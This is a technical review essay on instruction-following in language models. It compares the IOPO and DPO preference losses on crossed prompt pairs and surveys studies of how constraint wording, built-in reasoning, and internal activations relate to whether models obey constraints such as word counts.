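Suppose the output margin is 5 under the first prompt and −1 under the second, so the model ranks the wrong response higher for the second prompt. The joint loss adds the two margins to get 4 and comes to 0.02. Separate sigmoid losses for the two prompts are 0.01 and 1.31, or 1.32 in total. In the next update, ordinary DPO gives the misranked pair a weight of $1-\sigma(-1) = 0.73$, while IOPO gives it $1-\sigma(4) = 0.018$, about a fortieth as much.

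At the start of training, though, all the margins are zero and every weight is 0.5, so all three losses have the same gradient, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla(a+d-b-c)$. Their gradients diverge only as the margins grow, so it would be surprising if the losses led to very different models.

None of the three losses rewards a preference between responses that doesn't depend on the prompt. Ordinary DPO pushes such a preference back towards zero, while the other two losses don't change it because it cancels out of them. In theory, ordinary DPO is therefore the better loss for clean crossed pairs.

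Some of IOPO's preference pairs have bad labels. Its data pipeline chooses with equal probability whether to add, delete or revise constraints, so before filtering, about two thirds of the second prompts come from adding or deleting. These edits usually leave one response good for both prompts, but ordinary DPO still trains the model to rank that response lower under one of them. The joint loss can leave the margin under that prompt near zero and get its total from the other prompt, which may help when some labels are wrong.

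The extra weight that DPO's gradient gives to misranked pairs may also help less than the formula suggests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, cite evidence that DPO rarely corrects such pairs and propose a loss that gives them less weight.

### What IOPO's ablations separate

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the crossed pairs with each kind of comparison alone. The output-only version is presumably ordinary DPO on IOPO's data, with a separate sigmoid for each margin, because a single sigmoid on the summed margins would be the IOPO loss again. The table gives strict IFEval accuracy and the share of TRACE's multi-constraint prompts on which the model met every constraint:

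| Data and loss | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, DPO | 52.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Crossed pairs, output only | 56.7 | 77.9 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Crossed pairs, input only | 55.1 | 77.3 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| Crossed pairs, IOPO | 59.9 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 70.7 |

On IFEval, the new data with an unchanged loss accounts for 4.0 points of Qwen's 7.2-point gain and 6.4 of Llama's 6.7. On TRACE, it accounts for none of the gain of 1.7 or 1.5 points, which appears only with the joint loss.

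The paper's other scores follow the same pattern. It reports seven figures for each model, from TRACE, IFEval and CFBench. On average across all seven, switching to crossed pairs adds 1.4 points for both models, and switching to the joint loss adds another 1.5 for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama, so the data and the loss contribute about equally. But nearly all of the gain from the data comes from IFEval, which is scored by programs. On TRACE and CFBench, which GPT-4o scores, the data adds an average of 0.5 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama, while the joint loss adds 1.2 and 1.7.

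One argument for crediting the loss is that IOPO matched or beat both single-comparison versions on all seven figures for both models. This is weaker evidence than 28 independent comparisons would be, because the strict and loose IFEval scores come from the same responses, as do the three CFBench scores, and each model seems to have had only one IOPO run. If that run happened to go well, all seven figures would rise together.

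One result that favors the data is Llama's on IFEval, where IOPO's loss added only 0.3 points to what DPO achieved with the same pairs. This result doesn't show what about the data helped, because the baseline's pairs differ from the crossed pairs in several ways.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct was shown the winning answers and wrote deliberately worse ones to serve as the baseline's losing responses, so a model trained on them may learn to recognise the worsened answers without using the prompt. This would not work on the crossed data, because each response wins under one prompt and loses under the other.

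The crossed data also contains a second perfect-scoring response for every example. *What Matters in Data for DPO? (2025)* concludes that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. Both of IOPO's datasets required perfect scores for preferred responses, so average quality should be similar, but the crossed set has roughly twice as many different preferred responses. Some of the "data" effect could therefore come from these extra good answers rather than from changing constraints.

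Zhang and colleagues checked whether IOPO's gains came simply from training on more text. They ran DPO on two pairs per example, $y_1$ over $y_2$ for the first prompt and the reverse for the second, to use the same number of tokens as IOPO. This run did better than the DPO baseline on IFEval with Qwen but worse on two of the three CFBench scores, and it still scored below IOPO. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from modelling input and output preferences together.

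The token-matched run uses the same pairs as the output-only ablation and apparently the same loss, and the reported changes go in the same directions. They are probably the same experiment reported twice, so the token-matched result shouldn't count as extra support for the joint loss. It also changes both the amount of text and the kind of pair, so it can't separate their effects. The corresponding run for supervised fine-tuning, on both prompts and both good responses, also did worse than IOPO, which is some evidence that extra good responses don't fully explain the gains.

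### How much could be chance

None of the joint loss's four leads over output comparisons is large enough to establish that it helps. On TRACE, it leads by about 15 of 842 prompts for Qwen and 14 for Llama. On IFEval, it leads by about 17 of 541 prompts for Qwen and 2 for Llama. If two equally good models disagree on a fifth of the prompts, their scores will typically differ by around 13 prompts on TRACE and 10 on IFEval just because of which prompts were chosen.

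The data effect on IFEval is about 22 prompts for Qwen and 35 for Llama. By the same estimate, the effect is well beyond chance for Llama and borderline for Qwen. Input-only and output-only training differ by 9 prompts for Qwen and 3 for Llama, which is too few to rank the two training methods.

Results also vary between training runs on identical data. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, repeated their IFEval comparison with three random seeds. Their method (BPS) adds pairs with rewritten prompts and trains with ordinary DPO. In the main results, from a single run, it beat DPO without those pairs by 3.3 points on strict IFEval (86.7 to 83.4). Averaged over the three seeds, its lead was only 0.8 points, and it was slightly behind on strict accuracy for individual constraints. All three BPS runs scored below the main result, ranging from 83.7 to 85.4.

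IOPO leads output-only training by 3.2 points with Qwen, almost exactly the size of the lead that shrank to 0.8. The models and datasets differ, so IOPO's lead wouldn't necessarily shrink as much, but a single run can't rule out such a drop.

### Changing the data and nothing else

BPS also gives cleaner evidence of how crossed pairs affect a model, because the loss is the same throughout. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and kept those that broke some constraints but were otherwise sound. The same model then wrote corrected responses using hints from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pairing each correction with the failed response under the original prompt gave 1,443 ordinary pairs.

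For some failures, Gemini then wrote a second prompt that the failed response satisfies. If the original prompt asked for two bullet points and the response has three, the new prompt might ask for three. The failed response is then preferred over the corrected one. Only 282 of these reverse pairs passed the filters, making up a sixth of the final data. They reuse existing responses, so they don't add the extra preferred responses that complicate IOPO's comparison.

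Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 146 new crossed pairs, comparing responses by implicit reward per token. The model trained with DPO on the ordinary pairs alone ranked the correction higher under the original prompt 99.3% of the time. Under the second prompt, for which the failed response was right, it ranked that response higher only 6.8% of the time. The model had learned to favour the correction almost regardless of the prompt, which is the shortcut that the algebra allows.

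They then added 282 pairs of different kinds. The first two columns of numbers below are their average margins in favour of the right response. Half the sum of these margins measures how far the ranking moves with the prompt, and half the difference measures the general preference for corrections:

| Training data | Margin, original prompt | Margin, second prompt | Effect of the prompt | General preference | Right under second prompt |
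|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.541 | −0.349 | 0.096 | 0.445 | 6.8% |
| Plus repeated ordinary pairs | 0.517 | −0.334 | 0.092 | 0.426 | 6.8% |
| Plus mechanically reversed constraints | 0.213 | −0.057 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 32.9% |
| Plus BPS pairs | 0.293 | 0.011 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 62.3% |

Repeating ordinary pairs had no effect, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gains. Both kinds of reversal cut the general preference by about two thirds. Only the BPS pairs, whose prompts describe what the failed response does, also increased the effect of the prompt.

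The larger of the two changes is the fall in the general preference. Separate sigmoids push that preference down, but a joint sigmoid on these crossed pairs wouldn't, because the preference cancels from its margin. Wang and colleagues didn't test an IOPO-style joint loss, however, so we don't know how it would have done on their data.

The result has limits. The average margin under the second prompt ended barely above zero, and implicit reward measures how training changed a model's probabilities, not what the model writes. The test pairs also came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, which favours BPS over mechanical reversal. But accuracy rose similarly, from 9.3% to 61.6%, when a different model, Kimi K2.6, wrote and validated the second prompts in the test pairs. Human annotators agreed with the reversed label 99% of the time in a blind check of 200 pairs. The ranking result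 also held across three seeds, with average accuracies of 8.0% and 65.5%.

The effects on written responses were more modest, and some didn't depend on matching prompts to responses. On the third turn of Multi-IF, DPO on ordinary pairs lowered the score from 69.5 to 66.1, while BPS raised it to 70.5. As a control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the second prompts among the reverse pairs, so that each pair had a prompt written for some other response. The model trained on these pairs scored 68.3, about halfway between the DPO and BPS scores. Shuffled pairs can't teach a model which response fits a prompt, but they do discourage it from always preferring corrections. On IFBench, however, the model trained on shuffled pairs scored slightly below its starting point.

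Response length suggests the same tendency. DPO on ordinary pairs lengthened the average IFBench response from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, while BPS responses averaged 2,565.

Another comparison keeps the altered prompts and changes the loss. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their data with DPO and with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. Their data beat AutoIF's on IFEval by 17 points with DPO and 10 with KTO. On 200 prompts with altered constraints, the leads were 13 points with DPO and 9.5 with KTO. So the data helped under both losses, but more under DPO.

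### An experiment that would settle it

No published comparison cleanly separates the effect of the loss from that of the data. A decisive one would start with crossed pairs, using programs to check all four prompt-response combinations and confirm that each response meets every constraint in its own prompt and breaks one in the other. Replacing "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words" can produce such a pair, but adding a constraint usually doesn't. The same model should write both responses, so that style doesn't indicate which response is preferred.

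Three copies of the same model would then train on these pairs, one with output comparisons, one with input comparisons and one with the joint loss. They should see the same tokens in the same order, with both halves of each crossed pair in the same batch. A fourth copy would train with ordinary DPO on one-sided pairs with the same number of tokens, to measure the effect of the data. It would help to add the BPS controls, repeated pairs and shuffled prompts. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) applies part of this logic to a different problem by keeping the standard DPO loss so that only the construction of the pairs differs.

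It would not be quite fair to use one learning rate for every loss, as Zhang and colleagues did for DPO and IOPO. When both output margins reach 2, each separate sigmoid still has a weight of 0.12, but the joint one has fallen to 0.018, so the joint loss nearly stops training the model while DPO continues. Each loss needs its own learning rate and stopping point, chosen on constraints that appear in neither the training data nor the final test.

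The main outcome should be how often the models obey unseen types of constraint in text they write themselves. A general preference benchmark would be a poor substitute. Mao and colleagues' scores on such a benchmark fell when they added length instructions to the data, and readers could not tell from the scores whether the reward model had learned to apply those instructions.

A prompt-swap measurement would show whether any improvement comes from reading the prompt. For a crossed pair and a model $\pi$, define

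$$D(\pi) = \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x_1)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_2)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x_2)}$$

This is how much the choice of prompt changes the model's odds between the two texts. Any general preference for one text cancels out, including the effect of models giving longer texts lower probability. It has to be measured before training as well as after, because a capable model already changes its odds when the limit changes. Implicit rewards can't provide that baseline, since they are all zero before training.

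IOPO's margin equals $\beta$ times the increase in $D$ from the reference model to the trained one. The joint loss therefore optimises this increase directly, and a model trained with it could score well on $D$ without writing better responses, so $D$ should be a secondary measure.

The experiment would need more runs and more test prompts than usual. Judging by the spread of the BPS runs, detecting a difference of 1.5 points between two losses would take five or six seeds for each. Comparing one pair of models that precisely would take about 7,000 test prompts if the models disagree on a fifth of them. Programs can check the responses with little compute, and a BPS training run took only about 12 minutes on eight GPUs, so a small version is feasible.

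If the gains come from the data, the three losses should finish within a point or so of one another on unseen constraints, and all should clearly beat one-sided DPO. If the joint loss matters, IOPO should keep a lead over output comparisons across seeds. The test would then be worth repeating with some deliberately wrong labels, because a lead that appeared only with those labels would mean that the joint loss mainly compensates for bad pairs.

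## Whether models overlook constraints or cannot carry them out

How much input-side supervision can achieve depends on why models break constraints. Crossed pairs can teach a model which response fits a prompt, but the model still has to write that response. If it overlooks "exactly 50 words", training on prompts with different limits should help. If it recognizes the limit but miscounts, this training adds little.

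### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model describes Lisbon several times in exactly 50 words and then several times in exactly 150. Its typical lengths might look like this:

| Explanation | Lengths for "exactly 50" | Lengths for "exactly 150" | Should input-side supervision help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks the limit | About 120 | About 120 | Yes |
| A general preference for long text outweighs the limit | About 90 | About 190 | Yes |
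| The model can't count or plan well enough | 43 to 58 | 128 to 171 | Little |

The model fails nearly every time in all three rows, so a compliance score can't distinguish them. Comparing the responses can, because changing the limit has no effect in the first row but does have one in the other two. The middle row shows a kind of failure found in the BPS experiment, where a general preference for corrected responses outweighed the effect of the prompt.

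For the last row, training with a checker seems more promising, since it rewards the attempts that happen to satisfy the constraint. It may still be slow for some constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model this way, counting improved the least of the constraint groups in IFBench.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for simple tasks. It checks whether an answer is of the right kind as well as whether it is correct. For example, a model that answers "dry" when asked for the opposite of "hot" has probably registered the instruction but got the answer wrong, while one that answers with a French translation probably hasn't registered it.

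A model's written reasoning can also help show whether it overlooked a constraint or failed to carry it out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studies prompts with conflicting instructions and reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model failed to identify a relevant instruction if its reasoning omits or misstates it, and failed in execution if the reasoning reaches the right decision but the answer departs from it. This method only works for models that reason in writing, and what they write may not include everything that affects the answer.

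Without such evidence, the cause is mostly guesswork. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, sorted 20,726 broken constraints by pattern, using the text of each constraint and a judge model's reasoning. It warns that these labels are inferred, not observed causes.

Models sometimes overlook constraints and sometimes cannot carry them out. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one constraint at a time, it avoided commas every time and included required keywords 98% of the time, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time and met a specific character count 62% of the time. A model that generally ignored constraints would do badly on all of these, so the low scores are probably due to difficulty with counting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble with line lengths looks more like overlooking, because it appeared only when the prompt contained other style rules.

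### The same count in different words

If a model fails only because it can't count to eight, it should fail about equally often however the prompt asks for eight words. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using 100 short factual questions that each required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They worded the requirement in six ways and had 13 models answer each version of each question three times. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers were only a few words long regardless of the target length.

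The other eleven models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", a drop of 20.5 points before rounding. Another negative wording, "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words", lowered compliance by only 2.6 points, so the word "avoid" can't fully explain the larger drop.

Zhan and colleagues then tried two more positive wordings on nine of the models. The table gives the percentage of answers with exactly the right number of words:

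| Wording | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9 | 80.7 | 58.3 | 49.3 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 34.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7 | 35.7 | 56.7 | 21.7 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8 | 83.0 | 42.0 | 5.0 |

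Putting the number at the end of the sentence lowered average compliance by 18.2 points. Some of that drop is due to the longer sentence, but compliance was still 11.5 points lower than with the other long wording. The models also struggled with different wordings. Claude Opus 4.8 did well with the "avoid" wording but lost more than half its score when the number came last, while GPT-5.5 did well when the number came last and had a smaller drop with the "avoid" wording.

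Five annotators judged whether each wording required exactly N words, and they said yes at least 90% of the time for every wording they saw. They all said yes for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain wording.

Zhan and colleagues read the results mainly as a warning about benchmarks, since a score from one phrasing partly measures how well that phrasing suits the model. They reject any simple explanation based on negation.

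The target is the same in every row, so Claude Opus 4.8 must have been able to produce many of the answers it got wrong when the number came last. Some of its failures therefore come from how it takes in the instruction. It may have overlooked the number, or a familiar phrase may be better at triggering a counting skill that the model learned with that phrase.

The size of the errors suggests a mixture of causes. Under the plain wording, the average error was 0.71 words across all answers and about 1.4 words among the failures alone, which looks like miscounting. Under the "avoid" wording, the failures were off by about 4.2 words on average. Some wordings also led to answers that were far too short. For example, GPT-5.5 answered "Au" when asked for the chemical symbol for gold with "Use no word count except 5".

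A keyword test gives the clearest evidence of misreading. Seven models had to use a given word exactly once, which requires almost no counting. They left the word out 22.8% of the time under a plain wording, but 58.9% of the time under an "avoid" wording, as if the prompt had banned it. The problem was concentrated in certain models. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88.0% to 91.0%.

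With the "avoid" wording, average compliance with the strict JSON format constraint (JSON is a standard layout for data) rose from 13.1% to 20.6% across six models. Essentially all of that rise came from GPT-4o mini, so it isn't good evidence of a general reversal.

Training on prompts that word each constraint in many ways would address this sensitivity more directly than crossed pairs, which vary the constraint but not its wording. It would also work with the ordinary DPO loss. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so its scores may also understate how well it would do if it could draft and check its answers.

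### When the model reasons first

Reasoning before the answer should help with both problems. A model that writes out the constraints is less likely to overlook them, and one that has trouble counting can use the reasoning to plan.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval. A signal in the prompt's format switches these models' thinking mode on or off, so the same model can answer the same prompts with and without thinking. Only the final answer counts towards the score.

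Thinking lowered the share of prompts satisfied in full by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. That small change hides a lot of movement, because between 10% and 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or the other way. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 constraint types by how they changed:

| Group | Examples | Change with thinking, points | Change when answers had similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Number of words, how often a letter appears | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 |
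| Exact form (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 |
| Other (11 types) | Forbidden words, number of bullet points | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 |

Grouping the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results guarantees some of this pattern. A fairer test applies the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. On those models, planning constraints improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points and exact-form constraints worsened by 5.3 to 9.6 points, so the split isn't just an artefact of the grouping.

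The gain on planning constraints fits the view that models register these constraints but struggle to carry them out. The loss on exact-form constraints is harder to explain this way, because avoiding commas is easy. Length explains much of the loss, since thinking tended to lengthen the average final answer, and a longer answer has more chances to break the constraint. If each word has a 0.1% chance of bringing in a forbidden comma, a 150-word answer passes 86% of the time and a 220-word answer 80%. Among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10% to 30%, most of the loss disappeared. But these comparisons keep only 24% to 58% of the data and leave out the cases where thinking changed the length most.

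Senthil Kumar also checked whether the models mentioned the constraints while thinking. A search-ranking model scored each passage of the reasoning for relevance to the constraint, and the highest passage score was used. For planning constraints, this score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Its average was highest (2.82) in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a failure, compared with 1.28 in the 73 cases where thinking helped.

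This is some evidence that the models did not overlook the constraints, since they seem to have written about the ones they went on to break. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap. But relevance to a search query is a crude measure of reasoning. A model may also write more about a constraint that is hard for it to follow, which would hide any benefit of attending to the constraint.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in an earlier study, *When Thinking Fails*. They asked 14 models to reason step by step before answering, and IFEval scores fell for 13 of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct met 75.2% of constraints when it answered directly and 59.0% when it reasoned first. The researchers read the affected answers and found that reasoning models often focused on content and neglected simple rules, or added helpful extras that broke them. For instance, a model might add an English explanation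 to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

The two studies' results differ for some constraints. *When Thinking Fails* lists wrapping the answer in quotation marks among the constraints that reasoning helps with, but in the other study reasoning made Qwen3 worse at it. This may be because one study prompted models to reason and the other used a built-in reasoning mode.

Having a model review its work often made up for the drop in score caused by reasoning before answering. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reviewed its reasoning and answer and revised them if necessary, its score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it got by answering directly. So the model was able to meet many of the constraints it had broken the first time. With the same procedure, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score fell from 40.7% to 34.9%, perhaps because the model was too weak to judge its own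 work.

### What DPO teaches first

*What Do LLMs Learn First?* (ACL 2026) reports that during DPO, skills tied to prompt complexity develop early, while skills tied to distinguishing similar responses develop later. This is also evidence that preference training doesn't generally teach models to ignore prompts, since if it did, the first kind of skill shouldn't develop so readily.

*Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* (ICML 2026) finds a related split in which parts of the network DPO changes. A preference pair can be difficult because the prompt is hard to understand or because the two responses are similar. Complex prompts mainly drove updates to the lower layers, which process the text first, while uncertainty about which response was better mainly affected the upper layers. DPO therefore adjusts how a model processes prompts, at least when the prompts are complex.

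The two findings are evidence against a general failure to read prompts, but a model may still give too little weight to a particular constraint, even when its few words reverse which response is preferred. A prompt can be complex because of its subject, and a model can learn to understand the subject while ignoring a word limit. The BPS experiment found this kind of narrow failure after ordinary DPO.

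### Signs inside the model

If a model has overlooked a constraint, there may be signs of it before the answer begins. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for these signs with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text. They used activations from before the response to predict whether the response would comply.

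AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 and worked on new tasks, but they scored only between 0.50 and 0.56 on types of constraint that weren't in their training data. These probes therefore found no general signal for "about to comply" in the models, which were small and dated from 2023 and 2024.

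The signal was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard the task was, which fits the results on wording. When Heo and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that predicted success, compliance improved more than it did after random shifts. This suggests that some failures begin while the model is processing the prompt. Shifting the activations would be less likely to improve compliance if the signal reflected only difficulty.

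Probes have known weaknesses. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on many examples did better with random vectors than with a model's real ones, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. Early prediction also seems harder when much remains to be decided. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts whether answers will be correct and doesn't test constraints, found the signal harder to read when models reasoned at length. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states helped somewhat in judging compliance but were inadequate in more complex cases.

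Other researchers have measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. *When Thinking Fails* averaged the weight on the words that state the constraints while the model wrote its answer:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions in the answer, $C$ is the set of constraint tokens, and $a_j^{(t)}$ is the attention from position $t$ to token $j$, averaged over the attention heads in a layer. In most cases this value was lower when the model reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger in cases where reasoning made compliance worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

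Attention to the constraint falls partly because attention weights add up to one. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each gets 0.01. After another 400 tokens of reasoning, each gets 0.002, even though the constraint still gets as much weight per token as any other text. This dilution alone doesn't easily explain why attention falls further in failed cases, because the researchers found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance. But the reasoning may also restate the constraint, and a model that attends to the restatement scores lower on this measure even though it is still attending to the constraint's content.

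A later study, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern for a different kind of failure. The researchers took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its solution already met. The model should have been able to repeat its solution, but it often failed to solve the problem. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts, though it had answered all of those questions correctly before. On mathematics problems, models gave more attention to the constraint words when they failed than when they succeeded, even after adjusting for those words' share of the text.

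Failure here means a wrong answer to the problem, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that more attention to a constraint isn't always better. When eight models had to include up to 16 keywords, they satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Training a model to give more weight to constraints could therefore lead to more wrong answers, which a compliance score wouldn't measure.

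Attention measures also can't establish what caused a failure. A model may attend to the words "exactly 50 words" and still write the wrong number, or it may no longer need to attend to them because other activations already carry their meaning. A better test is to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes.

Senthil Kumar used activation patching. For constraints that a Qwen3 model met in one mode and broke in the other, he saved the activations from processing the prompt in the successful mode and inserted them into the failing run, one component of one layer at a time, then let the model answer again. He could repair 52% of the exact-form failures and 31% of the planning failures with at least one patch. In the cases that could be repaired at all, more than three quarters of the patches worked, so the repairs were not just lucky hits among dozens of attempts.

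The lower figure for planning makes sense if the benefit of thinking comes from the reasoning itself, which a patch to the prompt can't supply. For exact-form constraints, thinking mode seems to affect the answer before the model starts writing. The patch may work by partly restoring the shorter, more direct way of answering that the model uses with thinking off. That would fix the answer even if the model had registered the constraint in both modes.
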